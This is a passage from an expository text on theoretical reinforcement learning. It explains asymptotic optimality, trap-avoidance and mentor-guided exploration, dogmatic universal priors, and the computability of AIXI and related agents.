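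Two more results in the same paper limit what the weak form can offer. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because some computable environment runs the policy's own program and pays 1 only for an action that the program does not choose. The learner earns nothing there and the informed agent earns 1 at every step. (Against a computable learner that tosses coins, a similar environment can reward whichever action is less likely, which holds the learner to about half.)

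The other result is that with discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. Half of an agent's remaining weight at age $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps, so it looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, and exploring for that long uses up a fixed share of its life. For geometric discounting, however, Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

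### Why Bayes-optimal agents stop too soon

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that a Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 1/2. Lever B gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B always giving 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Its discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

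At step 0, lever B pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once and falling back on A if it fails has a value of

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 from A alone, so the agent explores early on. But suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will ever pay is now 1/103, and another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455.$$

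The agent never chooses B again. If B starts giving reward at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could get from then on. By the same calculation, a failure as early as step 9 is enough to end its exploration.

Orseau's theorem covers every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments, whatever its prior, and not only agents whose priors stop exploration from the first step. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment $\mu$ that gives a reward of 1/2 for staying put, while exploring at step $t$ leads to a run of zero rewards that uses up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. If the agent explored forever, its value at those steps would fall towards 0. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own value becomes accurate over time, so the estimate would have to fall towards 0 too. But the agent always gives $\mu$ at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$,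 and in $\mu$ it could get 1/2 by staying put, so the estimate cannot fall below $w(\mu)/2$. The agent must therefore stop exploring at some step. In an environment that makes exploration rewarding just after that step, its value stays 1/2 below the informed agent's permanently.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent learns correctly what its own behaviour earns but never finds out what other behaviour would earn. It is still doing the best it can given its beliefs, because the reward it misses is in environments it has good reason to think improbable.

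In narrower classes of environments, the agent may do better. Hutter showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in finite Markov decision processes where it can always get back to every state, provided that it looks further and further ahead as it ages. Exploring such an environment from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which is a vanishing fraction of the growing horizon. In the class of all computable environments, the agent needs an additional reason to explore. Lattimore's BayesExp therefore sets reward aside and explores for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

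### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps exploring when a Bayes-optimal agent would stop. It lost about 50 units in the bandit with the safe arm because it did not settle on that arm. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts the method to any countable class of environments. As in that bandit, the agent draws an environment $\rho$ from its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for it. It keeps to that policy for one effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight, and then draws again. This fraction shrinks towards zero over time. Drawing again at every step would not work as well in general, because an agent that keeps switching policies may never complete a long exploration.

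They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, with no special condition on the discounting. The proof relies on the fact that the agent keeps putting its beliefs to the test. Any environment $\rho$ that holds on to a substantial weight gets drawn again and again, and so does the true environment $\mu$. The agent therefore keeps following the optimal policies for both. If $\rho$ and $\mu$ disagreed about the results of either policy, $\rho$ would lose its weight. So when the agent draws a surviving $\rho$ late in life, with high probability

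$$V^{*}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\rho} \le V^{\pi^{*}_{\rho}}_{\rho} \approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\rho}}_{\mu}.$$

The inequality holds because $\pi^{*}_{\rho}$ is the best policy for $\rho$. The last term in the chain is what the agent earns by following $\pi^{*}_{\rho}$ in the true environment, and this is almost as much as the informed agent earns.

The result does not extend to the strong form. Leike describes a class of environments in which two unrewarded steps might lead to a better reward. Thompson sampling keeps drawing such environments, though less and less often. After the first unrewarded step, an informed agent that knew there was no better reward to find would turn back, but Thompson sampling continues to follow its draw. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the informed agent's, and such moments recur forever. Leike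 leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, though later papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it that way.

### An agent that explores in proportion to what it might learn

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, the "inquisitive reinforcement learner", which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Nobody had known whether any policy could be.

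Most of the time, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. It also considers "expeditions" of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps from which Inq expects to learn most, where learning means a change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. Inq takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain} \Big\},$$

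where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. It may also continue an expedition that it began some steps ago, but it decides again at every step. A three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36 at each step, so Inq may complete it through these separate decisions only about once in 47,000 opportunities. This looks wasteful, but it is how Inq avoids the weakness of Thompson sampling. An agent that locked itself into long expeditions would see its value drop every time it began one.

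The proof starts from the fact that Inq's uncertainty is finite. (Its prior shrinks slightly faster with program length than the usual universal prior to ensure this.) If Inq kept expecting to learn more than some fixed amount from an expedition, it would have at least a fixed chance of completing that expedition each time. It would then gain an infinite amount of information over its life, which is impossible. So the expected gain from every expedition goes to zero. Once Inq has nothing left to learn from even the most informative plan, it can predict the results of any plan of that length, including the best one. By then it also rarely explores, so it follows a nearly optimal policy almost all the time.

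This argument covers plans of any fixed length, so the theorem requires a bounded horizon. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, some fixed number of steps $m$ must cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight at every age of the agent. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition. If the horizon kept growing as the agent aged, the agent might never learn fast enough to keep up with it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would then fail and, more tentatively, that every other agent would too. They do not give a rate of convergence, and Inq is incomputable for the full class.

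### Optimal inside a trap

Every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal on the machine whose first pull is final. From the second step on, no action makes any difference, so a learner that chose the wrong lever does exactly as well as an informed agent would in the same position.

When Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definition, they pointed out that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately walked into a hell it could not leave. They thought this was unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. The 2019 paper on Inq acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself on its first step would also count as optimal.

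Asymptotic optimality is generously defined, and it also pushes agents into traps. Leike explains that an asymptotically optimal agent has to look inside every trap, in case it contains hidden treasure. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this in their 2020 paper. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. An event is accessible if recognisable opportunities keep arising in which some computable plan of fixed length would cause it with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends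 up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated". They prove nearly the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the opportunities must make up a positive share of all steps.

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, including plans that might destroy it. Suppose the agent carried out some plan only 50 times, although opportunities kept coming. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until someone carries out the plan for the 51st time, and then pays the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable if the true one is. The agent would see the same things in both, so it would never make the 51st attempt in this one either. Its reward would then stay well below the informed agent's, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. If each attempt at a plan has a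 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot leave such a question unanswered.

The theorem is alarming, but "incapacitated" covers any agent that has run out of recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be a severe loss for a person or an autopilot, and admit that it is no loss for a chess program. An agent whose designers had protected it from every danger would also count as incapacitated. The theorem also doesn't specify when this will happen. Its strongest assumption is that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, including those in which the 51st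 leap from a cliff leads to paradise. A designer who excludes such environments can avoid the conclusion, but must then be right about which ones to exclude.

### Where mistakes become cheap

Another way out is to assume that there are no traps. Leike calls an environment $\mu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big] \Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

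Both terms measure how well an informed agent can do from step $t$ on. In one, it has played optimally from the start, and in the other, it takes over at step $t$ from some other policy $\pi$, however bad. The condition requires the agent's position at step $t$ to matter less and less as $t$ grows. On the machine whose first pull is final, the two terms can differ by 1 at every later step, so the condition fails.

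In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret. The discounting has to satisfy three conditions:

- every step has some weight, since otherwise the agent would not care what it loses at the steps without any;
- the weights never increase, since an agent might otherwise save its worst behaviour for steps with little weight;
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, since otherwise one round of exploration could cost a fixed share of everything so far.

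The proof joins two comparisons. Recoverability ensures that the learner's position at a late step is nearly as good as the best policy's, and asymptotic optimality ensures that it plays nearly as well from there. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step $t_0$ after which the learner's expected discounted reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's. Leike then converts discounted values into plain totals and finds that the regret over $m$ steps is at most

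$$t_0 + \varepsilon\,(m - t_0 + 1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\, H_m(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon at age $m$. Divided by $m$, everything except $\varepsilon$ disappears as $m$ grows, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. But nothing in the theorem limits $t_0$, so it provides no rate. It is much weaker than the regret bounds for finite Markov decision processes, though it covers many more environments.

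Geometric discounting meets all three conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose the robot in a row of ten rooms earns 1 on every step that it starts in the last room. From the far end, it needs nine steps without reward to get there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those steps carry 61 per cent of the remaining weight at any age, so the share lost to a bad position never shrinks. Leike suggests weights of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ instead. With these, 95 per cent of the remaining weight falls within about the next 600 steps at age 10,000 and about the next 6,000 steps at age one million. The nine steps then carry about 4 per cent of the remaining weight at the earlier age and less than half a per cent at the later one.

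Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, if the discounting is suitable. The converse of the theorem is false, because the learner that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has very low regret but is not asymptotically optimal in mean. The theorem is also hard to apply to Inq, whose guarantee requires a bounded horizon, because with a bounded horizon even the ten rooms are not recoverable.

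### Asking someone who knows

A learner that cannot test a lever safely might ask for help. Suppose a mentor chooses the right lever with probability $q$ in either world on the machine whose first pull is final. A learner that lets the mentor make the first pull has a regret of $(1-q)T$ in both worlds. With $q = 0.9$ this is $0.1T$, far below the $T/2$ that no learner can beat in both worlds on its own. The regret still grows in proportion to $T$, and is zero only if the mentor never picks the wrong lever.

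Kosoy studied this approach in 2019 under the name delegative reinforcement learning. As Cohen and colleagues summarise it, her learner acts in a finite Markov decision process whose state it can observe, and it takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the learner's regret is finite. Where there are traps, the mentor evidently also has to avoid them, as the lever example shows. The rule also depends on states recurring, because in a general environment the learner may never be in the same situation twice, and then it would have nothing to copy.

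Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for general environments. It works much like Inq, except that it never explores on its own. It starts with a prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. At each step it estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor together from watching the mentor act for the next few steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it chooses for itself, it takes the action that is Bayes-optimal under its current beliefs.

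They prove two things about Mentee. The probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit its value is at least the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \big( V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \big) \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

Like Inq's, the theorem requires a bounded horizon. It also requires priors with finite uncertainty that include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor. The reasoning is again that there is only a finite amount to learn. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee can predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own earned less. As with Inq, the theorem gives no rate, so it can't be used to predict how many questions Mentee will ask.

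This is a lower standard than matching the informed agent, and part of the earlier problem remains. The formula compares Mentee with its mentor starting from the history Mentee has produced, so if Mentee falls into a trap, the mentor is judged from inside the trap too. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee could still destroy itself by taking an action it wrongly believes to be good.

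They tested Mentee on a grid of ten by ten cells. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and falling into one meant a reward of −30 at every later step. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test favours Mentee, since its mentor has perfect knowledge of the only danger in the grid, but it shows that a helper with no skill beyond avoiding traps can be enough.

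A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise the danger in time, because it interferes less with the agent, but they doubt that a human always could. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent began one. An agent that explores only by handing control to its mentor stays close to what the mentor would do anyway, even if the mentor couldn't explain why the alternatives are dangerous.

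## Whether the score depends on an arbitrary choice of prior

A Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring keeps the bias from its prior. AIXI's bias comes from the choice of programming language, because the universal prior gives more weight to environments that shorter programs in that language can describe. The theory gives no reason to prefer one language over another, and a bad choice can make AIXI behave as badly as any agent could.

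### What the usual assurance covers

Any universal language $U$ can run programs written in another language $V$ with the help of a translator. If the translator takes $c$ bits, then for every environment $\nu$

$$K_U(\nu) \le K_V(\nu) + c,$$

so the weight of $\nu$ under $U$ is at least $2^{-c}$ times its weight under $V$. Theorists call this the invariance theorem, and it is the usual reason for not worrying about the language.

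For prediction, the theorem means that a different language changes the number of errors only by a constant, as Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). By Hutter's bound, a 100-bit translator between the languages adds at most 139 errors to the limit for a sequence that the informed predictor would guess perfectly. The language does matter early on. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some language makes that continuation the most probable. They suggest giving the predictor existing scientific knowledge first, so that it never has to predict from a short sequence.

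An agent that acts has no such protection. On the machine with two levers whose first pull is final, one prior might give world 1 a weight of 0.6 and another might give it 0.4. The weights differ by at most a factor of 1.5, yet an agent using the first prior pulls lever A and an agent using the second pulls lever B. Whichever world is real, one of the two agents never earns any reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

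### The dogmatic prior

Their main example is a prior that makes AIXI obey an arbitrary policy for fear of punishment. Leike's thesis has the version that is easiest to follow:

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, such as 0.01.
2. For every environment $\nu$, define a copy $\rho_\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the agent's first departure from $\pi$, the copy pays 0 for ever.
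3. Multiply all the original weights by $\varepsilon$ and give the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ to the copies, in proportion to the weights of the environments they imitate.

The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\rho_\nu.$$

The copies already belong to AIXI's environment class, since a program for $\rho_\nu$ needs only a program for $\nu$ and one for $\pi$. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is as much a universal mixture as $\xi$ was. (The 2015 paper uses a single copy of the whole mixture, to the same effect.)

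Suppose the agent has obeyed $\pi$ so far. If it continues to obey, originals and copies agree about what it will earn, which is $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$. If it departs, it earns at most 1 in the originals and exactly 0 in the copies, so

$$\text{value of departing} \;\le\; \varepsilon \cdot 1 + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = \varepsilon.$$

As long as $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ is above $\varepsilon$, obeying is the only optimal action.

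An example with one environment and its copy shows why experience does not help. In the environment, lever A always gives a reward of 0.2 and lever B always gives 1. The copy is the same except that pulling B leads to zero reward for ever. Let $\pi$ be "always pull A". With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent values B at 0.01 and A at 0.2, so it pulls A and receives 0.2. Both hypotheses predicted that reward with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.01 and 0.99. After a million pulls the weights are still the same, and the agent has collected 200,000 while the informed agent has collected a million. One pull of B would refute the copy, but the agent never tries it because it values B far below A. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia", and here the prior is chosen deliberately to produce it.

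*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a run of this kind on a small grid. Under the agent's prior, the squares next to it are probably traps that would impose a penalty of 5 units at every later step. The agent never leaves its corner, where the penalty is 1 unit per step, although the grid contains no traps.

The dogmatic prior causes a worse problem than the under-exploration that Orseau found under every universal prior, because it can prevent even a single exploratory action. Leike gives some examples. If $\pi$ predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI scores one third, less than random guessing would. In a bandit, AIXI can get stuck on any arm that gives a reward above zero. AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of future punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

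### How far the scores can move

By making $\varepsilon$ small enough, one can hold AIXI to $\pi$ for all the steps that carry appreciable weight. For any computable policy, then, some prior produces an AIXI whose value is within a chosen margin of that policy's value in every environment. Leike and Hutter derive three consequences for the Legg–Hutter score:

- An AIXI built with one prior can score almost the minimum under another. Some computable policy comes as close as one likes to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate it.
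- Any given AIXI can also score almost zero on a scale designed against it. Put a weight of 0.99 on an environment where its first action leads to 0 for ever and any other first action leads to 1 for ever. It then scores at most 0.01, while the best policy scores at least 0.99.
- Any computable policy can score almost the maximum under some prior, even "do nothing".

None of this contradicts the proof that AIXI gets the highest score, because the proof assumes that the agent and the score use the same prior.

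If the agent has a finite lifetime, the choice of machine can even make every policy optimal. Suppose the agent has two actions and lives for $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which every program starts with an $m$-bit key, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions at each step where the key has a 1. All keys are equally likely, so every sequence of actions has the same consequences on average. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

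Leike also disables AIXI*tl*, the cut-down version of AIXI, which runs only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate their own value. He builds a machine that first checks whether a search for a contradiction in standard arithmetic has succeeded, and outputs an impossibly high value if it has. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine works exactly like the original. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no program can have the required proof, and AIXI*tl* has nothing to run.

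### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Before these results, AIXI had another claim to optimality that seemed not to depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this condition whichever universal prior it uses, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets it when the class is all computable environments.

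In the two-lever machine, for example, if the class contains only worlds 1 and 2, pulling A ten times is clearly inferior to trying A and switching if it fails. The class could also include a world 3, where the first pull never pays and the rest depends on the second. If the second pull is A, that pull and all later ones pay 1, and if it is B, nothing ever pays.

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
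|---|---|---|---|
| A ten times | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| A first, then the lever that pays | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The stubborn policy is no longer inferior. The general proof works in the same way. If some rival did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to choose differently after some history that both can produce. We can then construct an environment where $\pi$ beats the rival. It replays the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 for ever otherwise. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program contains only a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Because they are so simple, the result also holds for much narrower classes of environments.

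The choice of prior can also reverse a ranking. The policy $\pi$ scores higher than the rival under a universal prior that gives nearly all the weight to a buddy environment for $\pi$, and lower under one that gives nearly all the weight to a buddy environment for the rival. This holds for any two policies that ever act differently while rewards still count.

### Why the informed agent is unaffected

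The informed agent's definition depends only on the true environment, so changing the prior weights on the environments in the class changes neither its policy nor its value. It also leaves the regret of any fixed learner unchanged. Comparison with the informed agent therefore shows the failure of the dogmatic agent, which never pulls lever B and has a regret of 0.8 per pull. The dogmatic agent has no shortfall against the Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior, because it is that agent. Anyone who prefers a comparator with the learner's own information has to accept this zero shortfall or find grounds for calling some priors unreasonable.

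The informed agent's value still depends on the rewards and on how they are weighted over time. In the earlier example, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and 0.9 at every later step, an informed agent with geometric discounting waits once $\gamma$ is above about 0.526. If every step counts equally, it takes the immediate reward when its lifetime is two steps and waits when it is three. But the choice of rewards and weights expresses what the designer wants from the agent, whereas a preference for one programming language over another usually does not.

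### Accepting a relative score

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, a view they attribute to a 2014 paper by Peter Sunehag and Hutter. A relative score is coherent if one states the machine along with the number, but it is a weak measurement. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different figures but always put two days in the same order of warmth, whereas changing the universal prior can change which of two agents scores as more intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, though it also listed freedom from subjective criteria among the measure's advantages.

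One could instead keep only the claims that hold under every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this rule for a theory built on algorithmic probability, and calls it normal practice in the field. The rule works well for long-run prediction. Some general facts about the Legg–Hutter score also hold under every universal machine, such as that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. But the buddy environments show that no ranking of two agents that behave differently does. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly says that any structural property that held despite the specific choices in the definition "would surely be weak", and proposes other ways of comparing agents.

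### Looking for a natural machine

Many theorists feel that the machines behind these results are contrived and that a sensible choice would avoid the problem. Legg and Veness have some evidence for this: they built their test on the first simple machine they tried, and minor modifications to it left the results qualitatively the same. This evidence, which they call a single data point, suggests that ordinary machines give reasonable results with the agents Legg and Veness tested, but it doesn't establish what makes a machine ordinary.

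In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a definition of a natural computer. He started from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, according to his abstract, which is reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). He considered universal computers emulating one another at random and asked how often each would appear in the long run. A stable set of frequencies would have given a natural weighting of all computers, but he proved that none exists. Restricting the process to a subclass of computers may remove some of the dependence on the choice of computer, but someone then has to choose the subclass.

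Another proposal is to admit only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their own figures also suggest that the rule could still admit the dogmatic machine. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that machine needs a translator of at most 7 bits to run the original one. The translator in the other direction grows with the complexity of the policy, but "do nothing" is a very simple policy. Seven bits would raise Hutter's limit on a predictor's errors by fewer than ten, yet they are enough to stop an agent from ever trying the better lever.

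Requiring a symmetric prior does not make the score independent of the choice of prior either. A symmetric prior gives each environment the same weight as its twin with reversed rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores one half. Suppose the first reward signals which of two levers, A or B, is good. In one pair of twins, A is good after a 1 and B after a 0. In another pair, the reverse holds. An agent that follows the first pair's rule always chooses the wrong lever in the second pair. Shifting enough weight from one pair to the other therefore reverses its ranking against an agent that follows the opposite rule, even though the prior stays symmetric and the random agent still scores one half.

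Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over all universal machines by placing a "hyperprior" on them and multiplying each machine's weight by the probability it gave to a set of training sequences. The total excess error, in bits, is less than $-\log_2$ of the hyperprior's weight for the true source. If that weight is $2^{-50}$, the predictor loses at most 50 bits in total, or 0.05 bits per sequence over a thousand sequences. But Young also proves that every such average is itself an ordinary universal prior for some single machine, and acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. Training data weaken this dependence. The guarantee covers only prediction, so it does not rule out a dogmatic agent.

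### Human tasks and more data

Genewein and colleagues treat the choice of machine partly as an opportunity, since one could choose a universal machine that favours tasks of human interest instead of strictly limiting the measure to them. That choice would be deliberate but still open to dispute, and it might not prevent dogmatism. The dogmatic prior is possible because the class contains hells. Hutter's guarantee for Bayes-optimal agents in Markov decision processes without traps holds whatever the prior. Human tasks such as surgery and driving include irreversible mistakes, so a class that covers them can contain imaginary disasters as well as real ones.

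Genewein and colleagues also suspect that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This should work well for prediction. Whether it helps a dogmatic agent depends on how the agent gets the data. An agent that only observes records of other people pulling lever B has not itself departed from $\pi$, so the original environment and the punishing copy predict those records equally well. The theorem applies to every history consistent with $\pi$, however much data the agent has observed.

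The agent gets useful evidence by departing from its policy. Someone could steer it for a while, and Leike notes that a Bayesian agent learns enough when another policy explores sufficiently for it. BayesExp explores without such help, and its guarantee holds on any machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the lever example, it would have to pull B while 99 per cent confident that it would never earn anything again.

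## What incomputability does to the comparison

Choosing a universal machine determines which version of AIXI is the benchmark, but no program can compute exactly what that agent would do. How much this matters depends on how closely a program can approximate AIXI. Even a perfect approximation would leave a separate problem, because AIXI acts on its world from outside, while a real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world.

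### Degrees of incomputability

A program can sometimes approach an answer that it can never confirm. To guess whether a program ever halts, we can run it and answer "no" while it runs, then switch to "yes" if it halts. This method changes its answer at most once and is eventually right about every program. But while the answer is "no", we never know whether it is final.

A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to it. We can stop the program at any time and take its latest guess, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but we have no way to know how long that is.

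The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how often their statement has to alternate between "there is" and "for every". "This program halts" needs only one of these phrases: there is a step at which it halts. "This program prints infinitely many 1s" needs both: for every step, there is a later step at which it prints a 1. If a program halts, we eventually see it, but no finite amount of output can settle whether the 1s go on for ever. Three levels matter for ideal agents:

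- $\Delta^0_1$: computable;
- $\Delta^0_2$: limit computable, the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach;
- $\Delta^0_3$: limit computable with the help of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that settles whether any given program halts.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) placed the ideal agents in this hierarchy, and Leike added BayesExp. An agent in the right-hand column has a value within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

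| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent, computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| Informed agent, environment that a program can only approach from below | $\Delta^0_3$; in some environments not limit computable | limit computable; in some environments not computable |
| AIXI | $\Delta^0_3$; not computable on any universal machine | limit computable; on some universal machines not computable |
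| BayesExp | $\Delta^0_3$ | limit computable |

The margin has to hold after every possible history. A lookup table of AIXI's first moves scores close to AIXI but does not qualify, because it is useless once the table runs out.

Leike and Hutter also had to treat the agent's lifetime as an input. For any fixed finite lifetime, the optimal policy is a finite table that some program could store, so even AIXI would count as computable.

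### Why ties are the obstacle

Exact optimality is harder than near-optimality because no program can always tell whether two actions are equally good. If their values differ, good enough approximations eventually show which is larger, but if the values are equal, the approximations keep getting closer together without ever confirming it.

Suppose an informed agent reads the text of a program $p$ and then pulls one of two levers. Lever A pays 1 with probability 0.5. Lever B's probability depends on $p$:

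- if $p$ halts at step $k$ and prints "B", it is $0.5 + 2^{-k}$;
- if $p$ halts at step $k$ and prints "A", it is $0.5 - 2^{-k}$;
- if $p$ never halts, it is 0.5.

This environment is computable, since running $p$ for longer gives the probability as precisely as one likes. The optimal policy is to pull the lever that $p$ prints, or either lever if $p$ never halts. But no program can follow this policy for every $p$. If one could, we could write a $p$ that computes which lever that program pulls after reading $p$, then prints the other one.

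An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 avoids this difficulty by running $p$ for six steps. If $p$ has halted by then, the agent knows which lever is better. If not, the levers differ by at most $2^{-7}$, or about 0.008, so it can choose either. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that if the optimal value is at some level of the hierarchy, a near-optimal policy exists at the same level, while their exactly optimal policy may be one level higher.

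For AIXI, the better action can be impossible to compute even when it is ahead by a clear margin. One can construct a universal machine that gives a large weight to an environment with two choices. The first gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The second gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment stops. The better action is ahead by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of optimal has to choose correctly, and a program for such an agent would solve the halting problem.

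### What can still be measured

The informed agent can serve as a benchmark when the experimenter knows the environment completely. If the number of steps is finite and a program gives all probabilities and rewards as exact fractions, the backward search through the tree finds the exact maximum and every tie. If a program only approximates the probabilities, the search still finds the maximum to any desired precision.

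An unlimited future is no obstacle either, provided that the discount weights are computable and the environment never stops. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards more than 51 steps away carry less than half a per cent of the weight, so one can ignore them when calculating the value to within 0.01. The search tree may still be far too large to work through, but in a small Markov decision process many histories lead to the same state, and standard planning methods use this to find the answer quickly.

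The distance to AIXI is much harder to measure. Leike and Hutter's proofs imply that a program can compute better and better lower bounds on AIXI's score, but the proofs give no matching upper bounds. The same is true of a computable agent's score on this scale. Suppose that after a day of computing, the lower bounds are 0.60 for AIXI and 0.50 for the agent. The difference of 0.10 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gap. Another day might raise the figures to 0.62 and 0.61, or to 0.75 and 0.50.

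Theorists can still prove results about AIXI without calculating its value, as they can about the informed agent in regret bounds. But Leike and Hutter propose that any model of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research. Leike then modifies BayesExp, replacing its exactly optimal choices with ones that come within a margin of optimal, and the margin shrinks over time. The modified agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal, if the horizon grows slowly enough.

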